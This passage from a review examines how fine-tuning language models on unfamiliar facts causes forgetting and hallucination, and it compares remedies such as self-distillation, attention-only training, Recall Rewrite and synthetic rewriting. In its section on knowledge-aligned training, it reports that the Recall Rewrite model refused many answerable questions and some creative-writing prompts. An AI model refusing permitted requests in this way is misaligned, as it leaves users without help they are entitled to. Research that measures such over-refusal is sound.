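Ye and colleagues then ranked every weight by how much fine-tuning had changed it relative to its original value, and reset the most changed ones to their original values. Resetting 20% of the weights in the model trained on 1,920 never-completed facts raised test accuracy from 45.0% to 54.8%, recovering most of the accuracy it had lost. Accuracy on the training questions fell only from 16.6% to 15.2%. Resetting 60% of the model's weights left it unable to answer.

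The researchers conclude that up to 90% of the updates in fine-tuning add nothing to a model's knowledge. This percentage is a share of the summed relative changes to the weights, so a tiny adjustment to a weight that started near zero can count heavily. The recovery in accuracy is better evidence that much of the change was unnecessary.

Long training can lower test accuracy even when the data contains no unknown facts. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, applied SliCK to Qwen2-7B and fine-tuned it with LoRA on MaybeKnown facts alone. Test accuracy peaked at 33.0% and fell to 30.5% by the end of 25 passes, a larger drop than PaLM 2-S had shown with the same kind of data over 50 passes.

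The researchers also sorted the facts again after fine-tuning. The model now gave correct greedy answers to 3.4% of the 71,855 facts that had been Unknown, none of which were in the fine-tuning data. Some of this is chance, because facts near the boundary between categories can switch when the test is repeated on an unchanged model. But the weights may already have contained a few "Unknown" facts that the original prompts failed to elicit.

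### How many passes a new fact takes

If some facts are partly stored before fine-tuning, a model should learn those faster. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) tested this in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* with 800 medical terms and their catalogue numbers, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the right number for only 2.8% of the terms. The researchers also sampled 50 answers for each term and counted a fact as latent knowledge if at least one answer was correct.

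They then trained the model with LoRA for 20 passes, with five wordings of each fact in every pass. It learned the facts it had latent knowledge of after 2.9 passes on average and the others after 11.4. By the end, it had learned 98.4% of the first group and 69.7% of the second. Among the latent facts, those the model had produced more often in sampling took fewer passes to learn.

Nearly 12 passes over five wordings of each fact come to more than 50 exposures. Catalogue numbers may be particularly hard to learn because they are long strings of digits with almost no pattern. When Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 400 terms from a second catalogue, it learned to give the right number for only 5.8% of the terms they had held back.

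Dang and colleagues avoided the problem of hidden knowledge by inventing people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B some of these facts through continued pretraining, so they could be sure which ones it knew. They normally fine-tuned for three passes, but used 20 when they wanted the model to learn most of the unknown facts too. When every training example of one type was unknown, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Errors in SliCK's labels are unlikely to explain the original result, since the harm also appears when it is certain which facts are known. In 2026, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* reported the same two stages as Gekhman and colleagues. The model learned the format within two passes, then its accuracy on other known facts fell by about 15 points as it learned new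 ones. Its accuracy stayed stable when the new facts were left out of training.

The number of passes needed also depends on how much each update changes the weights. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, trained the same Llama model as Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, also with LoRA, but with a learning rate 100 times as high. In ten passes, the model learned 500 unknown facts almost perfectly and 98% of a set of 3,000, even without extra wordings of each fact. When they added ten well-known facts for every unknown one, the model learned only 48% of the 3,000 in the same number of passes.

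A model can therefore learn new facts quickly if a developer trains it aggressively and on little else. Gekhman and colleagues also tried learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower than their main setting, and the harm from unknown facts remained. Pletenev and colleagues' model also scored lower on outside question-answering benchmarks after learning the new facts.

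## Why learning new facts makes models hallucinate, and how far this can be avoided

Fine-tuning PaLM, Llama and Qwen models on unfamiliar facts has lowered their accuracy on familiar ones. Researchers have offered three explanations, which suggest different remedies.

### Imitation, capacity and interference

The oldest explanation, which Leo Gao gave in 2021 and John Schulman and Yoav Goldberg gave in 2023, is that a model trained to imitate answers learns to answer whether or not it has the relevant knowledge, because every training example rewards a confident answer. If whoever wrote the answers used facts the model lacks, the model learns to produce statements that only look like knowledge. This should happen whatever the facts are about.

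According to the capacity explanation, a network has limited room for facts, so new ones displace old ones. If this is right, the damage should be widespread and grow with the number of new facts.

The third explanation is interference. A network may store facts about similar things partly in the same weights, so that learning one fact disturbs the others. If so, learning new facts should mainly damage the model's knowledge of similar things.

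All three explanations could be true at once. Imitation most naturally explains why a model invents answers to questions it could never answer, while capacity and interference explain why it gets wrong the questions it used to answer correctly.

### Answers to unfamiliar questions

The best evidence for imitation comes from Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They reasoned that a model can't easily learn the right answers to unfamiliar training questions, but it can lower its loss by learning what such answers usually look like. Its best option is a "blind guess" that ignores the question:

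$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training questions $x_i$ and their target answers $s_i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, the best blind guess matches the frequencies of the answers. If 30% of the unfamiliar birthplace questions in training have the answer "London", the model should give London a probability of 30% on any unfamiliar birthplace question.

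Kang and colleagues tested this by training two Llama 2 7B models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In the first model's training set, the correct letters were spread evenly over A to D. In the second's, the target for every unfamiliar question was B or C. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even split over all four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

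They then used TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and changed the target answer for unfamiliar training questions to "I don't know". The model gave that reply more often as the test questions became less familiar. When they instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to randomly chosen questions, the model's refusals no longer depended on what it knew. Kang and colleagues added supporting experiments with Mistral 7B in the 2025 version of the paper.

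Reinforcement learning gave similar results. One reward scheme gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong answer or for declining to answer. A random guess among four options then earns $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$ points on average, which is better than the −3 for declining. The model guessed under this scheme, but declined to answer when declining lost no points.

How a model answers unfamiliar questions therefore depends heavily on the answers it was trained to give to such questions. But these experiments concern questions the model couldn't answer in the first place, so they don't explain why it forgets facts it knew.

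### How known facts are lost

The most detailed study of forgetting is *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, by Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues. They used the SliCK method to select 8,000 facts that Qwen 2.5 1.5B always stated correctly and 8,000 that it never did. The facts covered relations such as the countries of places, capitals and the languages of written works. They held out other well-known facts of the same kinds for testing.

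Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% within two passes, then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. Training on the known facts alone gave 96% accuracy. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B behaved similarly, ending at about 85% when trained on the mixture and 95–97% when trained on known facts only.

The small model's accuracy fell more on less securely known facts. On facts it had produced correctly under some prompts but not others, accuracy fell from 64% to 43%. Even training on known facts alone reduced accuracy on the most weakly known ones, from roughly 16% to under 5%, perhaps because training on easy facts made the model less likely to retrieve harder ones.

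### Invented towns and random identifiers

To separate the three explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which real country each of a set of invented places was in. They named some places by recombining pieces of real names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and gave others random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

The model learned all the new facts in both cases, but a million recombined names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million identifiers lowered it by no more than 4. When the answers were invented country names or random codes, a million recombined names still lowered accuracy by 38 to 41 points, and a million identifiers by about 4.

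The researchers also made names that were partly recombined and partly random. They used cosine similarity to measure how closely the model's internal representation of each kind of name resembled its representations of real cities before fine-tuning. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

| New place names | Similarity to real cities | Drop after 10,000 new facts |
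|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Recombined, with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Recombined, with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

These results are strong evidence against limited capacity as the explanation, at least at this scale. If the network had been full, a million identifiers should have displaced as much as a million names. A rough calculation also suggests that there was plenty of room. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, so a million facts hold under 8 million bits. At the 2 bits per weight that Tan and colleagues found for adapters, storing them would take less than 1% of the model's 1.5 billion weights.

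It is less clear that the test rules out imitation. Both conditions contained the same number of unknown facts, so a model that had simply learned to answer without knowing should have got worse by the same amount in both. But the identifiers look nothing like ordinary place names, so a model could learn to name a country after a code beginning "Loc_" without changing how it treats real names. A habit of guessing learned on unfamiliar town names would spread more easily to other town names, and the more random the training names looked, the less it would spread, which is the pattern in the table. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that their result is hard to reconcile with a "purely behavioral account".

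The held-out questions were also about facts the model had known well, so they can't show whether training on identifiers made it more likely to invent answers to questions it had never been able to answer, which is the error that imitation explains best.

The model's wrong answers could help decide between the two explanations. If learning that Bergadena is in Greece makes the model more likely to place Milan there, its wrong answers about each city should tend to match the answers it learned for the most similar new names. If the model has picked up a habit of guessing, its mistakes should reflect the overall mix of training answers.

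Measurements inside the network also give some support to the interference explanation. The researchers measured how far the representation of each held-out place in a middle layer moved from its original state, using 1 minus the cosine similarity. In the first pass it moved by about 5% whatever the training data, probably because the model was learning the format. It then stayed there when the training data used identifiers, but reached about 11% when the data used recombined names. A change in answering habits alone would not obviously cause this further movement.

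### A memory with overlapping keys

Kaplan and colleagues explain these results with a simple model of memory. Each subject $x$ has a vector $k_x$, its key, and each answer $y$ has a vector $u_y$. The memory is a matrix $W$ that adds up all the stored pairs, and $s_y(x)$ is the score it gives to answer $y$ for subject $x$:

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)} k_x^{\top}, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x$$

Here $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$. The keys are not all at right angles to each other, so every lookup returns traces of other facts along with the stored answer. If they were, looking up Milan would return only the vector for Italy.

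One training step on a new subject $x_j$ with answer $a_j$ adds another pair to the memory:

$$\Delta W_j = \eta \, (u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j) \, k_{x_j}^{\top}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. For an old subject $x_h$, this changes the score of answer $y$ by

$$\eta \, \langle u_y, \, u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j \rangle \cdot \rho_{jh}$$

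where $\rho_{jh}$ is the overlap between the two keys. Suppose the part before the dot equals 1 for Greece. If Bergadena's key has an overlap of 0.7 with Milan's, learning about Bergadena raises Greece's score for Milan by 0.7. With an overlap of 0.1, the same lesson raises it by only 0.1.

The small disturbances from many new facts accumulate. Let $S_h = \sum_j \rho_{jh}^2$ be the total squared overlap, $d$ the number of dimensions of the keys, and $m_h$ the original lead of the right answer over its strongest rival. What matters is how large this lead is compared with the typical size of the accumulated disturbance:

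$$R_h = \frac{\sqrt{d}\; m_h}{\eta\,\sqrt{S_h}}$$

According to Kaplan and colleagues, the chance of forgetting falls as $R_h$ rises. Forgetting is therefore more likely with more new facts, more similar names or a higher learning rate, and less likely when the model was already sure of the fact. This last effect fits the larger losses among less securely known facts.

Taken literally, however, the formula is hard to reconcile with the researchers' results. With an average overlap of 0.45, a million identifiers give an $S_h$ of at least $1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.45^2 \approx 200{,}000$. Ten thousand recombined names can give at most 10,000, because no overlap exceeds 1. By the formula, the identifiers should have done more damage, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. Cosine similarity may overstate the relevant overlap if the representations share a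 large component unrelated to which place they represent.

Kaplan and colleagues call the account qualitative. Its derivation also assumes that each new fact has a different answer and that the keys stay fixed, but their experiments reused the same countries many times and the representations moved. The account explains well why similar names should interfere, but it can't yet predict how much a model will forget.

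### Less attention to names

Dang and colleagues found a different change inside the network in their experiments with invented people. As the share of unknown facts rose, the model paid less attention to the person's name just before it began the answer, and its accuracy fell.

*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) proves in theory that training on little-known facts can lead a model to ignore the subject's name and give a generic plausible answer, even when it has stored the right one. The model may learn to do this because a name is of little use when it doesn't know the person. In experiments with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, training on lesser-known facts lowered accuracy by 5–10%, although all the facts were true. This is similar to the blind guessing that Kang and colleagues describe, except that here the model also gets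 questions wrong that it could have answered correctly.

The mix of training examples matters for the same reason. Dang and colleagues made a growing share of one type of fact, such as people's universities, unknown to the model. Accuracy fell gradually at first if the training data kept the remaining known facts of that type, but without them even a few unknown facts reduced it severely. A model has to read the person's name to get the known universities right, and training only on unknown ones removes that need.

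The damage also spread to other types of fact and to real-world questions from Wikidata. To find out how it spreads, the researchers trained the model on reasoning tasks that used unknown facts, then tested it on variants of those tasks. Shared wording mattered more than shared meaning. Accuracy fell by 25.6% on the original task, by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording.

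Given this result, "semantic" may not be an accurate label for the recombined names that Kaplan and colleagues use. "Bergadena" has no meaning, but it looks like a place name and contains pieces of real ones. The damage could spread because the model treats the new name as a city, or because the name shares tokens with the names of cities the model knows. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

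Dang and colleagues also tested a simple repair, which they call KnownPatch. They trained a model on unknown facts, then finished with a batch of known ones that made up 20% of the data. Accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and on the Wikidata questions it was slightly higher. Mixing the same examples at random worked less well. The repair helped even with types of fact that were missing from the final batch, so much of the knowledge that seemed forgotten must still have been in the weights, and the model had only stopped retrieving it.

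### Learning the task without the facts

Developers often fine-tune a model to teach it a task, without needing it to learn the facts in the examples. Kaplan and colleagues found that in these cases, training only part of the network can avoid most of the damage. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, made up of attention heads, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position in the text separately. The table shows the final accuracy of Qwen 2.5 1.5B with several methods.

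| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward parts only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention parts only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, known facts only | none in the data | 95.8% |

With attention-only training, the model learned the task, answering 94.6% of the known training questions correctly, but it learned almost none of the new facts. Training only the feed-forward parts gave nearly the same result as training everything.

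The choice of part may matter only because it limits how many new facts the model learns. When the researchers trained smaller pieces of the feed-forward part, held-out accuracy was 92% when the model learned 9% of the new facts and 88% when it learned 24%. In an appendix on the larger models, they warn that training the whole attention part isn't restrictive enough and recommend training just one of its matrices. But this contradicts the measurements they refer to, in which training the whole attention part did slightly better than training any single matrix.

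### Learning the facts without forgetting

Self-distillation is meant for developers who do want the model to learn the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the format. They froze a copy of this model as the teacher, then trained the original on the full mixture with an added penalty for departing from the teacher's predictions:

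$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(\theta; \theta_1)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\tau^2}{|M|} \sum_{j \in M} \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(z_{\theta_1,j}/\tau) \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(z_{\theta,j}/\tau)\big)\right]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, $\theta_1$ is the teacher's weights, and $M$ is the set of token positions in an example. The softmax function converts the scores $z$ into probabilities, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how concentrated those probabilities are on the top choice. The researchers used $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$.

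It may seem odd that a model can learn a new fact while the penalty pulls it back towards a teacher that doesn't know it. Take an answer of one token, and set $\tau$ to 1 to keep the calculation simple. If $q(y)$ is the teacher's probability for token $y$ and $a$ is the correct token, the total loss is smallest when the model's probabilities are

$$p(y) = \frac{\mathbf{1}[y = a] + \lambda \, q(y)}{1 + \lambda}$$

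where $\mathbf{1}[y=a]$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. If the teacher gave the correct token 2%, then with $\lambda = 1$ the model ends at 51%. That is enough to make it the first choice. The other 49% stays divided among the alternatives in the teacher's proportions, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would keep pushing them towards zero.

With this method, held-out accuracy ended about 2 points below its peak instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Methods that limited changes to the weights protected accuracy much less, and the best of them, LoRA, ended at 83.4%. Limiting changes to the outputs probably works better because the disturbance shows up in the model's ranking of possible answers. In the experiment with 10,000 recombined names, applying the penalty to only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens protected the old facts almost as well as applying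 it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens did not protect them.

Self-distillation needs a set of known facts to prepare the teacher, and the teacher has to process every training example alongside the model. The results also depend on the settings. When the researchers raised $\lambda$ to 1.5, the model took considerably longer to learn the new facts. When they used the untouched base model as the teacher, the model learned the facts much more slowly and had lower held-out accuracy.

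Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* when they taught models news from after the models' training cutoff. They penalized the model for departing from the original Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.1$, it learned about as much as with ordinary fine-tuning, but at 0.3 and above it learned substantially less.

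They also tested a form of self-distillation in which the teacher has the correct answer in its prompt and corrects the model's own attempts. Three models trained this way each answered at most 10.25% of the news questions correctly, compared with 35.5–48.25% after ordinary fine-tuning. The attempts were mostly wrong at first, so the teacher had few useful attempts to correct.

In Zhu and colleagues' own method, the teacher again sees the correct answer, but the model learns from that answer instead of its own attempts. The model learned the news about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning, but the method didn't prevent forgetting. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the score of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fell from 58.6% to 36.5%, almost the same drop as with ordinary fine-tuning. Its MMLU score hardly changed. Kaplan and colleagues' finding of almost no forgetting may therefore depend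 on their short, uniform facts and on the known facts they mixed in.

### A test on ordinary instruction data

Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction data set in which facts appear only in passing. They measured accuracy on held-out facts from Alpaca and had another model compare the answers with reference answers.

| Training method | Answers preferred | Known facts, final | Change from before fine-tuning |
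|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% | |
| Standard fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% | −2.6 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | +3.1 points |
| Attention parts only | 47.2% | 86.0% | +4.3 points |

The paper emphasises that standard fine-tuning ended 7.4 points below its peak, but most of that drop cancelled an earlier gain. It finished 2.6 points below the original model, or about 6 of the 229 test facts. Both remedies did better than standard fine-tuning, but the differences are small enough that the test needs repeating on more facts. Preference scores can vary by a point or two between runs, so self-distillation's lead on them means little. Attention-only training probably gives slightly weaker answers.

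### Training only on what the model knows

Developers can also change the training data instead of the training method. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) compare several ways of limiting the training answers to facts the base model knows, which they call knowledge-aligned SFT. This approach isn't meant to teach new facts, so developers would have to supply those another way, such as by retrieving documents.

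They started with 3,468 prompts and human-written answers from the Open Assistant collection and prepared four alternative versions of this dataset. Two versions use earlier methods. FLAME replaces the answers to factual questions with the base model's own, and UNIT removes claims to which the base model assigns a low probability. The other two methods are new. One of them, Evidence Rewrite, keeps only the claims in the base model's answers that Wikipedia supports.

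Recall Rewrite tests each factual claim in the human-written answers separately. A stronger model writes five questions about the claim, and the base model answers each one twice. The claim stays if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. The stronger model then rewrites the text without the claims that failed, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains. For Qwen3 4B, about 79% of the claims passed.

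Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on each version, then asked the resulting models for biographies of 500 people. An automatic checker compared every claim with the person's Wikipedia page. The number of unsupported claims in the table is calculated from the published figures.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
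| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three-quarters of the unsupported claims, but it also halved the number of supported ones, because the model refused to write biographies for half of the people. When it answered, it made about ten supported claims per person, the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. The people it agreed to write about were probably better known, so these results don't show that it wrote better biographies of the same people.

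The paper describes a consistent trade-off between accuracy and coverage, but UNIT is an exception. It removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones. On a second test, which covered 500 real-world subjects including places and products, it raised the share of supported claims from 76.6% to 81.2% and slightly increased their number.

Because the versions differ in several ways, Becker and colleagues ran another experiment in which they changed only the share of the answers' factual claims that were known. When all were known, 51.8% of the claims in the biographies were supported, compared with 39.5% when half were known and 39.1% when none were. Nearly all the benefit came from raising the share from 50% to 100%. The answers with fewer known claims were also shorter, which could account for part of the difference.

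The model also refused less often as the share of unknown claims in its training data rose. All three training sets had 302 examples of refusing, but the model refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies after training on known claims only, 13 when half were unknown and 4 when all were unknown. Kang and colleagues' experiments suggest why. A model can learn to refuse when it doesn't know the answer if it sees refusals only in such cases, but if it also sees confident answers full of unknown claims, refusals no longer distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't. These results are good evidence for imitation in long answers, though removing unknown facts would also reduce interference.

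The refusals were not always justified. On a set of questions where half were unanswerable because they contained invented concepts, the Recall Rewrite model refused 79% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning, but 37% of its refusals were of answerable questions. It also refused 30 of the 541 prompts in IFEval, mostly requests for creative writing that required little knowledge.

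Later training can have a similar effect. Becker and colleagues tested the public versions of Olmo 3 7B Instruct from successive post-training stages. After supervised fine-tuning, 30.7% of the claims in the biographies it wrote were supported, and it refused 9 of 500 requests. After preference training and reinforcement learning, 51.8% of the claims were supported, and it refused 229 requests.

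## Teaching new facts so that the model can use them

A model may learn to answer one question about a new fact and still be unable to use the fact for anything else. Most experiments on new facts test the model with the training question or a close variant, so they can't show whether it can do more than recite the answer. If it can't, the reason may be that fine-tuning is a poor stage for teaching facts, or that the usual training data is too sparse, since it tends to present each fact a few times in much the same form.

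### A hundred news events

Raghavendra and colleagues asked direct questions about their 100 news events to test recitation, and two-step questions to test use. To answer a two-step question, such as "Who is the father of Spotify's most-streamed artist?", the model must combine the new fact with one it probably learned in pretraining.

They fine-tuned the Llama 3 8B base model and the version already trained on older multi-step questions to reason. The prompts were the direct questions, and each target contained a description of the event and the answer. In a separate test, they skipped this fine-tuning and put the event in the prompt. This imitates retrieval, in which software searches documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt, except that the prompt always contains the right passage. The table shows correct answers out of 100.

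| Model | Question | Before | After fine-tuning on the events | With the event in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Direct | 8 | 65 | 49 |
| | Two-step | 12 | 37 | 34 |
| Trained to reason first | Direct | 32 | 81 | 86 |
| | Two-step | 27 | 55 | 71 |

Raghavendra and colleagues' results are weak evidence for their conclusion that reasoning training helps a model absorb and use new facts. After fine-tuning on the events, the model with reasoning training answered 55 of 100 two-step questions correctly and the base model answered 37, but the first model had already been 15 questions ahead before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning added 28 correct answers for the model with reasoning training and 25 for the base model, and with only 100 questions a difference of three could easily be chance.

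The direct questions were also the training prompts, so the scores of 65 and 81 measure recitation. The two-step questions did not appear in training, so they better test whether the model can use the facts. Part of the base model's gain on them probably came from learning how to answer questions at all, since the earlier reasoning training had raised the score from 12 to 27 without teaching any of the events. The rise from 27 to 55 is harder to explain that way and suggests that supervised fine-tuning can add facts that a model can use.

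Reasoning training made a much larger difference when the event was in the prompt, with two-step scores of 71 and 34. The base model missed half of the direct questions even when the prompt contained the answer. Many of its errors therefore had little to do with what it knew. After fine-tuning on LIMA's 1,000 chat examples, it correctly answered 48 two-step questions with the event in the prompt.

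The model trained to reason scored 71 when it was supplied with the event, whether or not it had also been fine-tuned on it, and scored lower with fine-tuning alone. The fine-tuned models often recalled the event incorrectly, which the researchers could check because each answer began by recalling it.

They also tried continued pretraining, with three passes over the event descriptions. The base model then answered 35 direct questions and 16 two-step questions, far fewer than after supervised fine-tuning. So changing the kind of training did not help when the data still described each event in only one way.

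### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found a more severe failure to use learned facts. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as one stating that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". The name always came before the description for 30 of the celebrities and after it for another 30. Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all in the same order.

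| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The model answered correctly when asked who Daphne Barrington was, but not when asked who had directed "A Journey Through Time". Given the description, it assigned her name no higher probability than a random name from the training data.

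The loss function helps explain this. Training on a sentence that begins with the name raises the probability of the description given the name, but the loss doesn't reward producing the name given the description. The model can make the inference, since it easily reverses the fact when the sentence is in its prompt.

Most of these training examples were standalone sentences, but training on instructions that paired questions with answers gave a similar result. Llama models scored above 80% when the question came before the answer in the instruction, as it did in the test, and below 7% when the answer came first. Neither a much larger data set nor extra facts shown in both orders solved the problem.

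Berglund and colleagues suspect that the same thing happens in pretraining. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data.

Changes to the training method can reduce the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. Their models did far better on reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that a different fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy on one reversal task by about 70 points. One-way learning therefore results at least partly from ordinary next-token training, which both pretraining and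 fine-tuning use.

### Facts that are stored but out of reach

A model can also memorise a text perfectly yet be unable to answer questions about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six details, including the person's birth date, university and employer. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half, whose biographies were also in the original training data.

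| Biographies in pretraining | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One per person | 9.7% |
| Five per person, with different wording | 41% |
| One per person, with its sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five per person, with different wording and sentence order | 96.6% |

The models trained on one biography per person could reproduce the text almost perfectly, but the facts weren't available to later fine-tuning, even with larger models and more than a thousand passes over the biographies.

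To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each detail from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the text named it. The model had apparently linked the employer to the whole preceding passage, including the birth date and university, rather than to the person's name, but a question such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" supplies only the name. With five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could identify nearly all the details before the text mentioned any of them.

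This result complicates the elicitation view. Pretraining had put the facts into the weights, but fine-tuning on questions about tens of thousands of people did not enable the model to answer questions about the others. So if a base model never states a fact correctly, the fact may be missing from its weights or stored in an inaccessible form.

The timing of the questions mattered too. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people with the biographies from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. They advise developers to rewrite important documents in several ways and to include questions during pretraining, because fine-tuning is often too late.

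This advice may be too pessimistic for large language models, because these small models were trained only on biographies. Training on varied biographies of some people also improved the models' answers about people with only one biography. A model trained on many accounts of famous people might similarly learn more from a single document about someone new.

The training text also has to vary in the right way. Berglund and colleagues used paraphrases that changed the wording but never the order of name and description, so the model got no practice with the reverse order, on which it later failed.

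### Rewriting a small collection of documents

A developer with only one document on a subject can have a language model write variations on it. Yang, Band and colleagues did this in *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) with 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, uses GPT-4 Turbo to list the people, places and ideas in a document, then write about how each pair and each group of three are connected. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times the original amount.

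Continued pretraining on EntiGraph's text raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2% on 4,609 multiple-choice questions from the QuALITY reading test, where guessing would give 25%. The model could not see the documents during the test. Continued pretraining on the original documents alone lowered accuracy, and simple paraphrases helped much less than EntiGraph's text.

The model could use what it had learned for more than answering multiple-choice questions. After instruction tuning, it could summarise an article from its title and author. In one example, it also compared two articles by the same writer, although no synthetic text had discussed two articles together.

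EntiGraph adds no new facts beyond those in the documents. Suppose that one page says Anna works for Boris and another says Boris owns a mine. A model trained on these pages may learn both facts without connecting Anna to the mine, but EntiGraph can write a passage that states the connection. Yang and colleagues describe the effect with a simplified model in which the share of connections learned after $t$ synthetic passages is approximately

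$$\text{Acc}_t \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share that the original documents state directly, and $C$ depends on how much more can be deduced from them. The deducible connections fall into groups, where $\mu(k)$ is the share in group $k$ and $a_k$ is the chance that a passage covers a given connection in that group. If $a_k$ were 0.001 for every group, 1,000 passages would cover 63% of these connections, 2,000 would cover 86% and 3,000 would cover 95%. Each further thousand adds less, and rewriting the documents can't add connections that they don't imply.

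In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) got slightly better results with a simpler method. They used seven fixed prompts to have a language model rewrite a document as, for example, a case study, a discussion or a teacher's explanation. The table compares SPA with EntiGraph and with plain question-and-answer text on the same QuALITY test. In their experiments, Llama 3 8B scored 39.3% before training.

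| Kind of synthetic text | Model that wrote it | 27 million tokens | 455 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | gpt-oss-120b | 47.5% | 52.3% |
| SPA | gpt-oss-120b | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| Questions and answers | GPT-4o | 51.3% | not given |
| SPA | GPT-4o | 55.5% | not given |
| Questions and answers | GPT-4 Turbo | 53.0% | not given |
| EntiGraph | GPT-4 Turbo | not given | 56.2% |

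When gpt-oss-120b wrote the SPA text, the first 27 million tokens raised accuracy by 13 points, and the next 428 million added less than 5. Using GPT-4o as the writer instead gave about two-thirds of that later gain with no extra text. Stronger writers may help by drawing conclusions from the documents that the 8B model would not have drawn itself.

Tang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write its own training text, so no stronger model could have helped. It expanded 200 short passages from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, by a factor of about 4,000, to 120 million tokens. Training on this text raised the model's accuracy on questions about the passages from 31.3% to 91.3% without the passages in its prompt. The original model scored almost the same, 91.4%, with the passages in its prompt. Training on only 22 million tokens raised accuracy to 87.7%.

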